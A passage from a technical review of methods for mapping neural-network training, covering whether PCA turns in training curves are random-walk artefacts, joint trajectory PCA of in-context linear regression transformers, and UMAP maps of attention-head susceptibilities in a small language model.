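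For ordinary deep networks, the argument relies on their resemblance to linear models. Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, some on raw pixels and others on the output of fixed image filters. They made an InPCA map from these runs alone and then added the deep networks. For linear and deep networks together, this map was nearly as faithful as one made from all the runs, in which two axes have an explained stress of about 71 percent. It was less faithful for the deep networks alone, which is the fairer test because the map was made from the linear models.

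The linear classifiers' map works notably well for networks that fitted the training images perfectly, even though the linear classifiers never did. But both groups start near ignorance and move towards truth, and shared endpoints alone can make maps look similar.

The weights of trained networks also provide some evidence. In *The Role of Data in the Sloppiness of Deep Networks*, Chaudhari, Yang and Mao found that networks trained on sloppy data have many combinations of weights that can change a great deal without affecting the loss, while networks trained on non-sloppy synthetic data do not. This ties the data's spectrum to sloppiness in deep networks, but the finding is about the weights at the end of training, not the path of the predictions. A more direct test would train many network designs on whitened images and measure whether their paths are still as close at equal progress.

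## Could a random walk produce the same curve?

PCA produces smooth curves with clean turns even from a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction and nothing develops. This matters because Hoogland and colleagues treat turns in a training curve as possible boundaries between stages of development. The random walk here is the data itself, unlike the walks in PHATE, which move between existing data points.

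The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) recounts how a 2016 study applied PCA to a network's weights during training and found oscillations that were hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) works out what the curves of a random walk should look like and compares them with those of real networks.

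### Why the curve is smooth

Suppose a walk has two steps, one unit east from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then one unit north to (1, 1). The two ends are the farthest apart, so the first PCA axis runs from start to end and gives the three positions coordinates of −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The second axis separates the middle from the ends, with coordinates of −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24. The first coordinate rises steadily, while the second rises and then falls.

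Longer walks behave in much the same way if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, because any two random steps are then almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is close to $|t-s|$ times the squared step length. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same distance matrix, so PCA produces nearly the same picture each time.

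As in classical MDS, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of $MM^T$, where the rows of $M$ are now the walk's $n$ centred positions. Apart from the ends of the walk, the inverse of this matrix turns a list of numbers $u$ into $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$. Applied to $\cos(at)$, this returns the same cosine multiplied by $2-2\cos a$, so cosines are the eigenvectors. The walk's coordinate on axis $k$ is therefore

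$$x_k(t)\propto\frac1k\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the axis's share of the variance in a long walk is

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

That gives 61, 15 and 7 percent for the first three axes. The first coordinate moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second reverses direction once, halfway through, and the third reverses one third and two thirds of the way through. Plotting one coordinate against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when it vibrates in two directions at once. The first two axes give a parabola.

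Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly these curves. The steps don't have to be Gaussian, as long as they average to zero and spread over many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum changes little in a long walk, but in a short walk it moves some variance to the leading axes.

The effect appears well before 10,000 dimensions. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a walk in five dimensions still looks random after PCA. With 250 points in 25 dimensions it starts to look suspiciously orderly, and in 500 dimensions it forms a clean arc. One commenter says the first axis tends to hold at least 61 percent of the variance, no matter how few dimensions there are.

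### Nearly the same percentages

Hoogland and colleagues' language model comes close to these shares. Their other main model, a small transformer that learns to fit a linear rule to examples in its prompt, matches them less well.

| Trajectory | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

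Explained variance doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling them would leave all these percentages the same. The language model's close match therefore can't show that it moved like a random walk. The regression model's shares can't rule out a random walk either, because drift or changing step sizes would also alter a walk's shares.

Unevenly spaced checkpoints don't explain the match, because Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps and used 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints for the regression model's curve. They describe smoothing the curves after the projection, which would not affect the shares of variance.

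The early timing of the turns doesn't rule out a random walk, because a walk that slows down would also turn early. The language model's two main turns come 14 and 35 percent of the way through training, while the second coordinate of a walk with even steps turns at 50 percent. But networks usually change quickly at first and slowly later. If a walk's steps shrink steadily to a tenth of their original length, the turn moves to about 26 percent. If they shrink to a hundredth, it moves to about 16 percent.

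### What real networks do

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made their comparison with two image classifiers, a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50-v2 trained on ImageNet. They recorded the weights at every step during stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training. The ResNet's 25 million weights were too many for PCA, so they first projected them onto 30,000 random directions.

In the middle of training, the ResNet's curves looked almost identical to a random walk's. The main difference was extra movement along the first axis, which bent the ends of the parabola slightly outwards. The variances fitted a walk with a strong drift, where random steps are added to steady movement in one direction.

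That network went on to reach 71 percent accuracy on validation images, so a network can learn a great deal even when its training looks like a random walk. The learning may be mostly in the drift, with noise from the random batches producing the rest of the curve.

Training also pulls the weights towards lower loss. To include this, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a walk with a restoring force,

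$$x_t=(1-\alpha)x_{t-1}+\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the random step and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance from the minimum that each update removes. A walk that starts at the minimum first wanders off as if nothing were pulling it back. The pull grows with distance until it balances the random steps, at a radius of

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

step lengths. With $\alpha=0.01$, that is about 7 step lengths, which the walk reaches after roughly 50 steps. From then on it wanders around a sphere of that radius. In a high-dimensional space it practically never returns to the minimum, even though every step pulls it that way.

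Once the walk has settled on the sphere, the leading axes have similar variances and the curve is no longer smooth. Over 1,000 steps, a walk with $\alpha=0.0001$ looks like a free walk, but one with $\alpha=0.1$ does not resemble one at all. The linear classifier showed a similar change. It moved more directly than a random walk early in training, but by the middle of training all its variances except the first had become similar.

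Real loss landscapes are steeper in some directions than in others. The weights soon settle in the steep directions but keep moving in the flat ones, so the flat directions come to dominate a PCA plot of the weights. The most visible movement in the plot may therefore matter least to the loss. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this problem by using the models' outputs instead of their weights.

The distances between checkpoints give a rough check on how well a random walk describes the movement of a model's weights and outputs. If the gap between two checkpoints is ten times longer, the squared distance should be 10 times larger for a random walk and 100 times larger for a straight line. Kishino and colleagues found a factor of about 8 for the weights of the largest Pythia model late in training, close to the 10 expected of a random walk, while the model's outputs spread far more slowly. This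 result covers one stage of one model, so it doesn't show how outputs move earlier in training, when the interesting turns occur.

### Phantom oscillations

A trajectory doesn't have to be a random walk to produce these curves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but start at slightly different times, even when the original data don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023).

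*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* explains that when a system changes gradually and at a fairly even rate, the similarity of two moments depends mostly on the time between them. Each row of the similarity table is then roughly the row above shifted one place to the right, so the table's eigenvectors are close to sine and cosine waves, whatever system produced the data. The post adds that PCA gave similar waves in a 1994 book on human genetics.

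Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than randomness. A network that learned without any noise could still produce waves of rising frequency. So even if a simulated walk fails to match a training curve, the curve's turns may still come from how PCA represents gradual change.

Phantom oscillations follow a recognisable pattern in which each component has its own frequency and the slower ones explain more variance, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) points out. The study trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei and applied PCA to its internal representations of proton numbers. The plot was periodic, but it also separated even numbers from odd ones. The periodicity alone would be suspect, but the even-odd split is much better evidence that the network learned something, because smoothness would keep neighbouring numbers together.

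Dyer and Kording warn that more flexible methods have the same kind of problem. One of them, jPCA, looks for rotation in recordings of brain activity and can find it where there is none.

### Can a Lissajous curve still mean something?

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues say that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis, the result expected if nothing special is happening, and that a turn alone is not evidence of an important event. But they also think it is possible to be too cautious. A network might follow sine-like curves during only part of training, and that part might dominate the plot because it contains the largest movements.

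They therefore plotted each coordinate against time, next to those of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the models' coordinates resembled the walk's only during certain stages. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the whole curve as a random walk, but a walk with equal-sized steps is a weak null model, because one with shrinking steps would also have stretched, irregular-looking waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that, over the whole of training, both of their models resembled a walk whose steps shrink exponentially.

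Hoogland and colleagues have a stronger defence. They look for a form, which is a single point that the curve seems to orbit or turn at in all three plots of one axis against another. They argue that smoothing is unlikely to create the same feature in every plot.

This protection is weaker against a random walk than it sounds. An even walk has coordinates proportional to $\cos\theta$, $\tfrac12\cos2\theta$ and $\tfrac13\cos3\theta$. At its halfway point, the best-fitting circle is centred on the origin in both the plot of axes 1 and 2 and the plot of axes 2 and 3, so two of the three plots have the same centre without any development. Only the plot of axes 1 and 3 reveals the walk, because the curve there runs straight through the origin.

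Hoogland and colleagues also measure the distance from each checkpoint to the form, without smoothing, and find that it stays nearly constant for a while. This test is more useful because an even walk's distance from the origin has a rounded minimum at the halfway point rather than a flat one. Running the test on simulated walks would show how flat the minimum must be to count as evidence.

They also applied PCA to the language model's positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. The plots turned into Lissajous curves during training, as expected from a random walk. The informative result was that by step 6,400 the first axis explained 94.2 percent of the variance, far above a random walk's 61 percent. They concluded that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would help the model attend to recent tokens.

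*the purposeful drunkard* describes what can happen without such a comparison. Its author and a colleague were using a sampler, a program that takes random steps around a set of weights to explore the nearby loss. Their other measurements suggested that the sampler had settled, but a PCA plot showed an orderly curve, so they concluded that it must still be drifting in some hidden direction. The author later tried PCA on a plain random walk and realised that the curve could appear without any hidden drift.

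In the comments, someone else argues for keeping some of these curves. The commenter suggests that if a process really has stages, the first PCA axis tends to become a "developmental clock", and the second coordinate then reverses direction near the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle of the run. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof. A reversal away from the halfway step doesn't support the idea by itself, since a random walk that slows down also has one. Testing the idea would require a separate measure of how far development has progressed.

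### Checks that could tell them apart

The most direct check is to measure the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, simulate a walk that takes steps of those lengths in random directions, and run PCA on the result. A better control multiplies each real step by 1 or −1 at random before adding the steps up again. This preserves the timing and size of every step and the directions in which the network tends to move, but removes any consistent progress.

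Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein came closest to this. They measured how fast the training steps of a linear regression model shrank, simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate, and got very similar plots. In their published comparison, Hoogland and colleagues do not mention matching the walk's step sizes to those of their models.

Shuffling the differences between consecutive checkpoints and adding them back up tests whether the order of the steps matters. The start and end stay the same. If most shuffled runs turn in the same place as the original, the turn doesn't depend on the order in which the network learned things. Shuffling also spreads the large early steps across the run, so it works best alongside random walks with matched step lengths. None of the studies discussed here reports this test.

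A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test that breaks up the correlations in the data and compares the eigenvalues before and after. The result depends on how the data are shuffled. Shuffling whole checkpoints leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Shuffling every measurement separately removes all continuity, so a random walk would pass the test as easily as a developing network.

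Changing the checkpoint spacing is easy if the researcher has saved enough copies of the network. A sudden change in the network should stay near the same training step, but a phantom turn moves towards where the checkpoints are most crowded, because PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight. For an even random walk sampled at logarithmic intervals from step 50 to step 500,000, the second coordinate turns about 23 percent of the way through the walk instead of halfway.

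Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gentle bend look like a sharp corner. Hoogland and colleagues think this happened in a PCA plot by Olsson and colleagues (2022), because the corner became a rounded turn in their own language model, which they had saved more often. Smoothing, by contrast, rounds off real corners. Hoogland and colleagues' smoothing kernel for the language model more than tripled in width by step 30,000, so it would be worth checking whether the turns still appear with other widths.

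Similar plots from two random seeds don't rule out a random walk, because high-dimensional random walks all give nearly the same curve. A more useful test is to fit the PCA axes to one seed and project another onto them. Independent random walks go in unrelated directions, so the second walk should show almost none of the first walk's turn. The first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper reports forms for only one seed of each model.

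The most convincing evidence is an independent measurement that changes at the claimed turn. Hoogland and colleagues looked for this using the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to the current weights barely affect the loss, along with tests of what the models could do. In the language model, the forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700 are within 700 steps of stage boundaries they found from the coefficient. The match is weaker in the regression model, where one form, at step 168,900, is more than 40,000 steps from any main boundary.

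Xie and colleagues similarly checked their maps of recurrent networks by training classifiers on the hidden states. In both cases, the extra measurement is better evidence of a change than the curve is. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers fixed in advance how closely it had to match the curve, because many things change early in training and some will nearly match by chance.

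## What is gained by embedding many runs together?

A turn in the PCA curve of a single run may mean nothing. Embedding several runs on the same axes lets a researcher check whether the turn appears in all of them and whether it moves when the training conditions change.

### Language models that turn together

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used a joint PCA to study how language models learn to use earlier text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely when "Mrs" appears again.

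The team picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each token. They stacked the losses of 12 small models, with 200 checkpoints each, into one matrix and applied PCA to all of it. A second matrix held the losses of six larger models, with about 15 checkpoints each.

The paths turned sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as induction heads formed. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. The gap between their loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4.

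Only the one-layer model's path did not turn. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to pass along what came before each token, so a one-layer model cannot form one. The one-layer model was trained on the same text in the same order as the others, so the text alone can't explain why the other paths turned.

A one-layer model differs from deeper ones in other ways, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let each head use the previous token directly. One-layer models then showed the same improvement in using context. In small models, removing the induction heads made the model much worse at using context. The team also calculated how all 10,000 losses changed across the window, and found that removing an induction head partly reversed that change. This test uses the full lists of losses, so it doesn't depend on the PCA plot.

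For the larger models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as the models got better at using context. Olsson and colleagues caution that this timing is less surprising with only 15 checkpoints, and that something else, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both.

### Twenty-four runs on one set of axes

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, extended essential dynamics from one run to many by changing a single setting in steps. They trained small transformers on in-context linear regression. In this problem, a task is a list of eight hidden weights, $\mathbf t$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each sequence contains 16 inputs $x_k$ and their answers,

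$$y_k=\mathbf t\cdot x_k+\text{noise},$$

and the model has to predict each answer from the pairs before it.

The 24 training runs differed in task diversity, the number of tasks in the training data. Twenty-three runs each used a different number of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and one had an unlimited supply of new tasks. All the networks had 2.65 million weights, started from the same values and trained for 150,000 steps. Each finite task set contained all the smaller ones, so every finite set included the first task.

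To compare the runs, the team made 512 new sequences from that first task. They recorded each checkpoint's 16 predictions on each sequence, a list of 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. Each run has 2,203 checkpoints, so stacking the lists from all the runs gives a matrix with 52,872 rows. They applied PCA once to the whole matrix and plotted every run on the resulting axes, a method they call joint trajectory PCA.

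### Two known solutions

This problem is useful because mathematicians can work out two good ways to solve it in advance. Ridge regression assumes that the task could be any draw from the Gaussian distribution. It estimates the hidden weights as

$$\hat{\mathbf t}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^TX+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^TY,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and answers so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. It works equally well on tasks that never appeared in training.

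The memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of the $M$ training tasks. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf t}_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\mathbf t_m}{\sum_m w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-\mathbf t_m\cdot x_j)^2\right).$$

Suppose each task has one weight, and the two training tasks have weights of 1 and −1. The model is given one example, with $x=1$ and $y=0.6$. Ridge estimates the weight as $0.6/1.125$, or 0.53, while the memorising predictor estimates 1.00. If this is a new task with a weight of 0.6, ridge is much closer. But if it is the first training task and $y=1$, the memorising predictor estimates 1.00 and ridge only 0.89. Memorising therefore gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does worse on other tasks.

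Carroll and colleagues calculated both solutions' predictions on the 512 sequences and placed them on the finished map. Ridge is a single point, while the memorising predictor has a different point for each set of tasks. They left these points out of the PCA, so the two solutions did not influence the axes.

### A detour through ridge

Runs with few training tasks went directly to their memorising solutions. With more tasks, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning back to memorisation. With 362 or more tasks, the runs went to ridge and stayed there.

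The loss on new tasks changed in the same way. For runs with 16 to 128 tasks, it fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the models specialised.

| Training tasks | Solution at the end of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Memorising | 40 |
| 16 | Memorising | 2,570 |
| 64 | Memorising | 9,200 |
| 128 | Memorising | 14,700 |
| 256 | Between the two | 29,700 |
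| 512 | Ridge | 34,400 |
| Unlimited | Ridge | 150,000 |

The first axis mostly followed each model's loss on the first task, a rough measure of how far training had progressed. The second axis separated ridge from memorisation, and each run reversed direction along it when its loss on new tasks was lowest.

### Why this is better evidence than one turn

There is no reason to expect a random walk to turn towards a point calculated from a formula. Independent random walks would also be hard to show together on two axes. If 24 runs of about the same size all moved at right angles to one another, two axes could explain no more than about 9 percent of the variance. In the experiment they explained 27.5 percent, so the runs must have moved in partly the same directions. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since every model was learning to predict answers for the same task.

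The orderly change with the number of tasks is also good evidence, though the timing of the turns alone would not be enough. If more tasks only slowed training, phantom turns would also come later, even though ridge had nothing to do with them. But the runs would then follow the same path at different speeds, and these runs followed different paths and finished in different places.

Carroll and colleagues measured the loss on new tasks using different sequences from those used to make the map, so it provides a separate check. They say they treat the turns as meaningful only because this loss shows the same trend.

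### Why a run might leave ridge

The team's explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when many small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after $n$ training examples is roughly the one with the smallest value of

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n,$$

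where $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ its LLC. Because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, complexity matters most at first and loss matters most later. Suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge and an LLC 20 higher. Ridge is preferred until about 20,000 examples. More training tasks make the two losses more similar, and halving the gap delays the switch to about 43,000.

The measurements partly support this. Among the models that ended up memorising, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed ridge's LLC at around the task diversity where the detours began. However, it stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only approximated the memorising solution. The formula also implies that every run should eventually leave ridge, but runs with many tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may have needed more training, lacked the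 capacity to memorise so many tasks, or lost the flexibility to change.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a similar trade-off in linear regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. They estimated each solution's complexity by compressing its code and data into the smallest file they could. With only three fitted numbers for each set of 11 runs, their formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression. In the urn task, the time before a model switched to memorising grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Even models trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorisation, which suggests that Carroll and colleagues may have stopped training too early.

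But there may also be a real limit to memorisation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found the same temporary generalisation in another sequence-prediction problem. Above about 256 training tasks, its model could memorise only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none above about 5,000.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on splitting the memorising predictor into polynomial terms. The terms up to degree three depend mainly on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together they approximate ridge. The higher-degree terms pull predictions towards the individual tasks. Models that learn the lower-degree terms first will therefore make predictions similar to ridge's before they memorise the tasks, so in this account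 ridge is not a competing solution.

They showed this with kernel methods and random-feature networks, whose internal features stay fixed during training. These models cannot build one circuit for ridge and another for memorising, yet the random-feature networks generalised first and memorised later.

Turnbull and Simon also trained ordinary transformers, always on 256 tasks, and varied how closely the tasks matched a Gaussian distribution. They adjusted the tasks' fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian. Reducing it to 30 percent of its usual value delayed memorisation, and at zero the model kept generalising throughout training. Larger random task sets are usually closer to Gaussian, so this effect could explain much of the pattern Carroll and colleagues found when they varied the number of tasks.

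The joint map shows the same bend under either explanation. Adding the degree-three approximation to the map as another reference point could help compare the two explanations. After 15 examples with eight-dimensional inputs, the approximation recovers on average only about 63 percent of the hidden weights, whereas ridge recovers nearly all of them at this noise level. The runs might therefore pass closer to one of these two points than to the other.

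### What the map can hide

The two axes leave out 72.5 percent of the variance, so a run could appear to pass close to ridge while its predictions were far from it. Carroll and colleagues used the full lists of predictions to measure each run's distance to both solutions. These distances confirmed which runs had come close to ridge when their loss on new tasks was lowest, and which had ended up memorising.

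At high task diversity, the memorising predictor gives nearly the same answers as ridge regression, because thousands of random tasks approximate the full Gaussian distribution well.

The map also depends on which predictions the researcher records. The second axis relied most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence, where the two solutions differ substantially. The solutions give similar answers after enough examples, so a map made only from the last prediction might barely have shown the detour. The number of sequences mattered less, and 16 gave curves similar to those from 512.

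All the sequences came from one task, which limits what the map can show about memorisation. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two solutions. They could have partly memorised every task, or fully memorised only some, as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* would suggest. Repeating the projection with sequences from several training tasks would help distinguish these two cases.

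Logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave much the same picture as the full set, but evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different curves. The team found similar results with three smaller architectures but reported results from only one random seed for the main experiment, so it is unclear how much the bends would vary between repeated runs.

If the reference solutions are known, a researcher can skip PCA. Wurgaft and colleagues used the score

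$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the trained model, $G$ the generalising solution, $M$ the memorising one and $d$ the distance between their predictions. The score is 0 at the generalising solution and 1 at the memorising one. It uses every recorded prediction and is easy to compare across runs, but a score of 0.5 could mean that a model is halfway between the solutions or equally far from both. They therefore report the separate distances as well. PCA can still help to find a behaviour that nobody thought to include as a reference.

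Nobody has a formula for the solutions that models trained on ordinary text might pass through, but a shared space can still show whether different models change in the same direction. Kishino and colleagues compared how storing the weights in 8 bits changes different models' predictions. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.67 among nine models chosen at random from different families, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Some agreement within a family is expected because many of its members are modified versions of the same original model.

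## What does a gene-expression-style map of a language model show?

Wang and colleagues mapped a small language model at four points in training, treating each token in context as a cell and its 16 susceptibilities as the cell's gene expression. They looked for groups of tokens that form or separate, much as an embryologist watches cells specialise.

### What a susceptibility measures

In physics, a susceptibility measures how a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted the idea to language models. For an attention head $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility is

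$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

The covariance is over weights $w$ that vary randomly around a checkpoint. $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss on this token, $L$ is its average loss over all the text, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of head $C$ change.

When the value is negative, changes to the head that harm the model in general do extra harm to this prediction, and Wang and colleagues say that the head expresses the token. They read a positive value as suppression, meaning the head makes the token less likely.

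Suppose three settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Effect of the head on the token | Rise in the token's own loss | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict it | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | −0.020 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.007 |
| Makes it less likely | 0, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.020 |

The token in the middle row has a positive susceptibility although the head does nothing to it. This happens because the formula compares each token with the average, so a head's susceptibilities average to zero over the training text. A positive value may therefore mean only that the head matters less for that token than for most others.

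The same number also predicts how the head would respond to a small change in the training data. If $h$ is the extra share of the data given to one token in its context, then

$$\chi^C_{xy}=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\phi_C\rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0},$$

where $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ is the average of $\phi_C$ over the nearby weights and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. Making a token more common favours weights that predict it well. If those weights also tend to have a low $\phi_C$, the average falls and the susceptibility is negative.

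To estimate the covariance, Wang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of text, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They ran this process four times, with 100 recorded draws. The estimates therefore contain sampling noise, which could distort any structure that depends on small differences between tokens.

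### What UMAP keeps

UMAP reduces the 16 susceptibilities to three coordinates. It first finds each point's $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight,

$$v_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to the neighbour and $\rho_i$ is the distance to the closest one. The width $\sigma_i$ makes each point's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Two points may give their shared link different weights, $a$ and $b$, which UMAP combines as $a+b-ab$.

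A point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 101, 102 and 103, because subtracting $\rho_i$ leaves 0, 1 and 2 in both cases. The closest neighbour has a weight of 1, however far away it is. This is why UMAP draws sparse and crowded regions at similar densities.

UMAP then arranges the points on the page. It gives each pair a similarity $u_{ij}$ that falls with their distance there, roughly as $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$, and moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy,

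$$\sum_{i,j}\left[v_{ij}\ln\frac{v_{ij}}{u_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\ln\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-u_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart, but the push weakens quickly with distance. An unlinked pair adds about 0.010 to the sum at a distance of 10 and 0.002 at a distance of 20, so the sum depends little on exactly how far apart distant unlinked points are. According to the review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP still arguably preserves more of the overall structure than t-SNE.

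### The "rainbow serpent"

Wang and colleagues used the 3-million-parameter language model whose training curve Hoogland and colleagues studied. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers, and it trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The four checkpoints are at the ends of developmental stages that Hoogland's team identified.

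Each map contains 260,000 tokens in context, 20,000 from each of 13 sources such as computer code, legal opinions and emails. The researchers coloured the tokens by eight patterns, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, brackets and spacing. These labels come from the text and did not affect the layout.

| Step | Main features of the map |
|---|---|
| 900 | A thin body with the token types mixed together |
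| 9,000 | A group of spacing tokens has split off, but the rest are still mixed |
| 17,500 | The types form coloured bands, the body is thicker, and the spacing group has rejoined it at one end |
| 49,900 | The bands remain, and the spacing group is attached at both ends |

Wang and colleagues call the final shape a rainbow serpent. It is long because one principal component holds most of the variance, 98.8 percent at step 900 and 95.2 percent at the end of training. This component orders tokens by their average susceptibility across the heads, so the serpent's length mostly reflects a response that all 16 heads share. The differences between heads, which would show specialisation, are in the remaining 5 percent.

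The thickening comes from induction patterns, the repeated token pairs that induction heads help to predict. Among these tokens, the share of variance along the second PCA axis rose from 2.3 percent at step 9,000 to 6.4 percent at step 17,500, while the induction heads were forming.

Earlier studies had already tracked these heads through their attention patterns, and Baker and colleagues had used susceptibilities to separate them and their partner heads from the others in four copies of the model. The thickening is therefore a useful test of the map rather than a discovery.

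The spacing group, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin, was new. It consists of spaces and newlines that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens farther out along the fin tend to have more spacing tokens before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they don't explain how it would work.

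"Counting" may be too strong a description. An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so its output could shift gradually as spaces fill more of the context, even if the model never uses the number of spaces. Testing whether the model can tell 20 spaces from 21 when it needs to would help settle this. The fin also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the one used here often splits a run of spaces into many tokens.

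Three more models, with different starting weights and batch order, ended up with similar bands and a fin, but the fin split off from the body during training in only one of them. The final arrangement therefore seems more repeatable than the way it developed.

### The dispute over UMAP in biology

Biologists use UMAP widely, but *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* says it can exaggerate clusters, lose differences in density and create false trajectories. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that UMAP does more harm than good in exploring data.

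They reduced several sets of mouse cells to two dimensions with UMAP and t-SNE, then compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after. The Jaccard distance between the two sets of neighbours, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, averaged more than 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of a cell's original 30 neighbours are still among its nearest 30.

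Larger distances were also distorted. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the pictures had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. For groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the original data, the ratio between the largest and smallest distances was 4 to 200 times greater in two dimensions. Changing the number of neighbours could reverse the apparent direction of development.

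To show how arbitrary the shapes could be, researchers trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. This layout scored about as well as UMAP and t-SNE on two measures of the distances between and within cell types.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the two measures used, because both concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve. They instead checked how often a cell's neighbours in the picture belonged to its own type. The rate was above 90 percent for UMAP and t-SNE, and below 62 percent for the elephant and two-dimensional PCA.

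UMAP and t-SNE preserved only 15 to 40 percent of the ten exact nearest neighbours, and the elephant and PCA preserved fewer than 5 percent. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells of known types, and again only UMAP and t-SNE separated the types.

The two sides agree that distances in these pictures are unreliable and that researchers should not base further calculations on them. Lause and colleagues would still use the pictures to come up with ideas and then test them in the original data. That seems reasonable, since a picture with unreliable distances can still show a pattern worth measuring.

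By this standard, the serpent's coloured bands are its most reliable feature, because they depend on which tokens are neighbours and the labels did not come from clustering. Its thickness and the gap around the fin are less reliable. Reducing 16 dimensions to three should also distort the data less than reducing thousands of genes to two dimensions, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many neighbours their maps preserve.

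### Checking the serpent without UMAP

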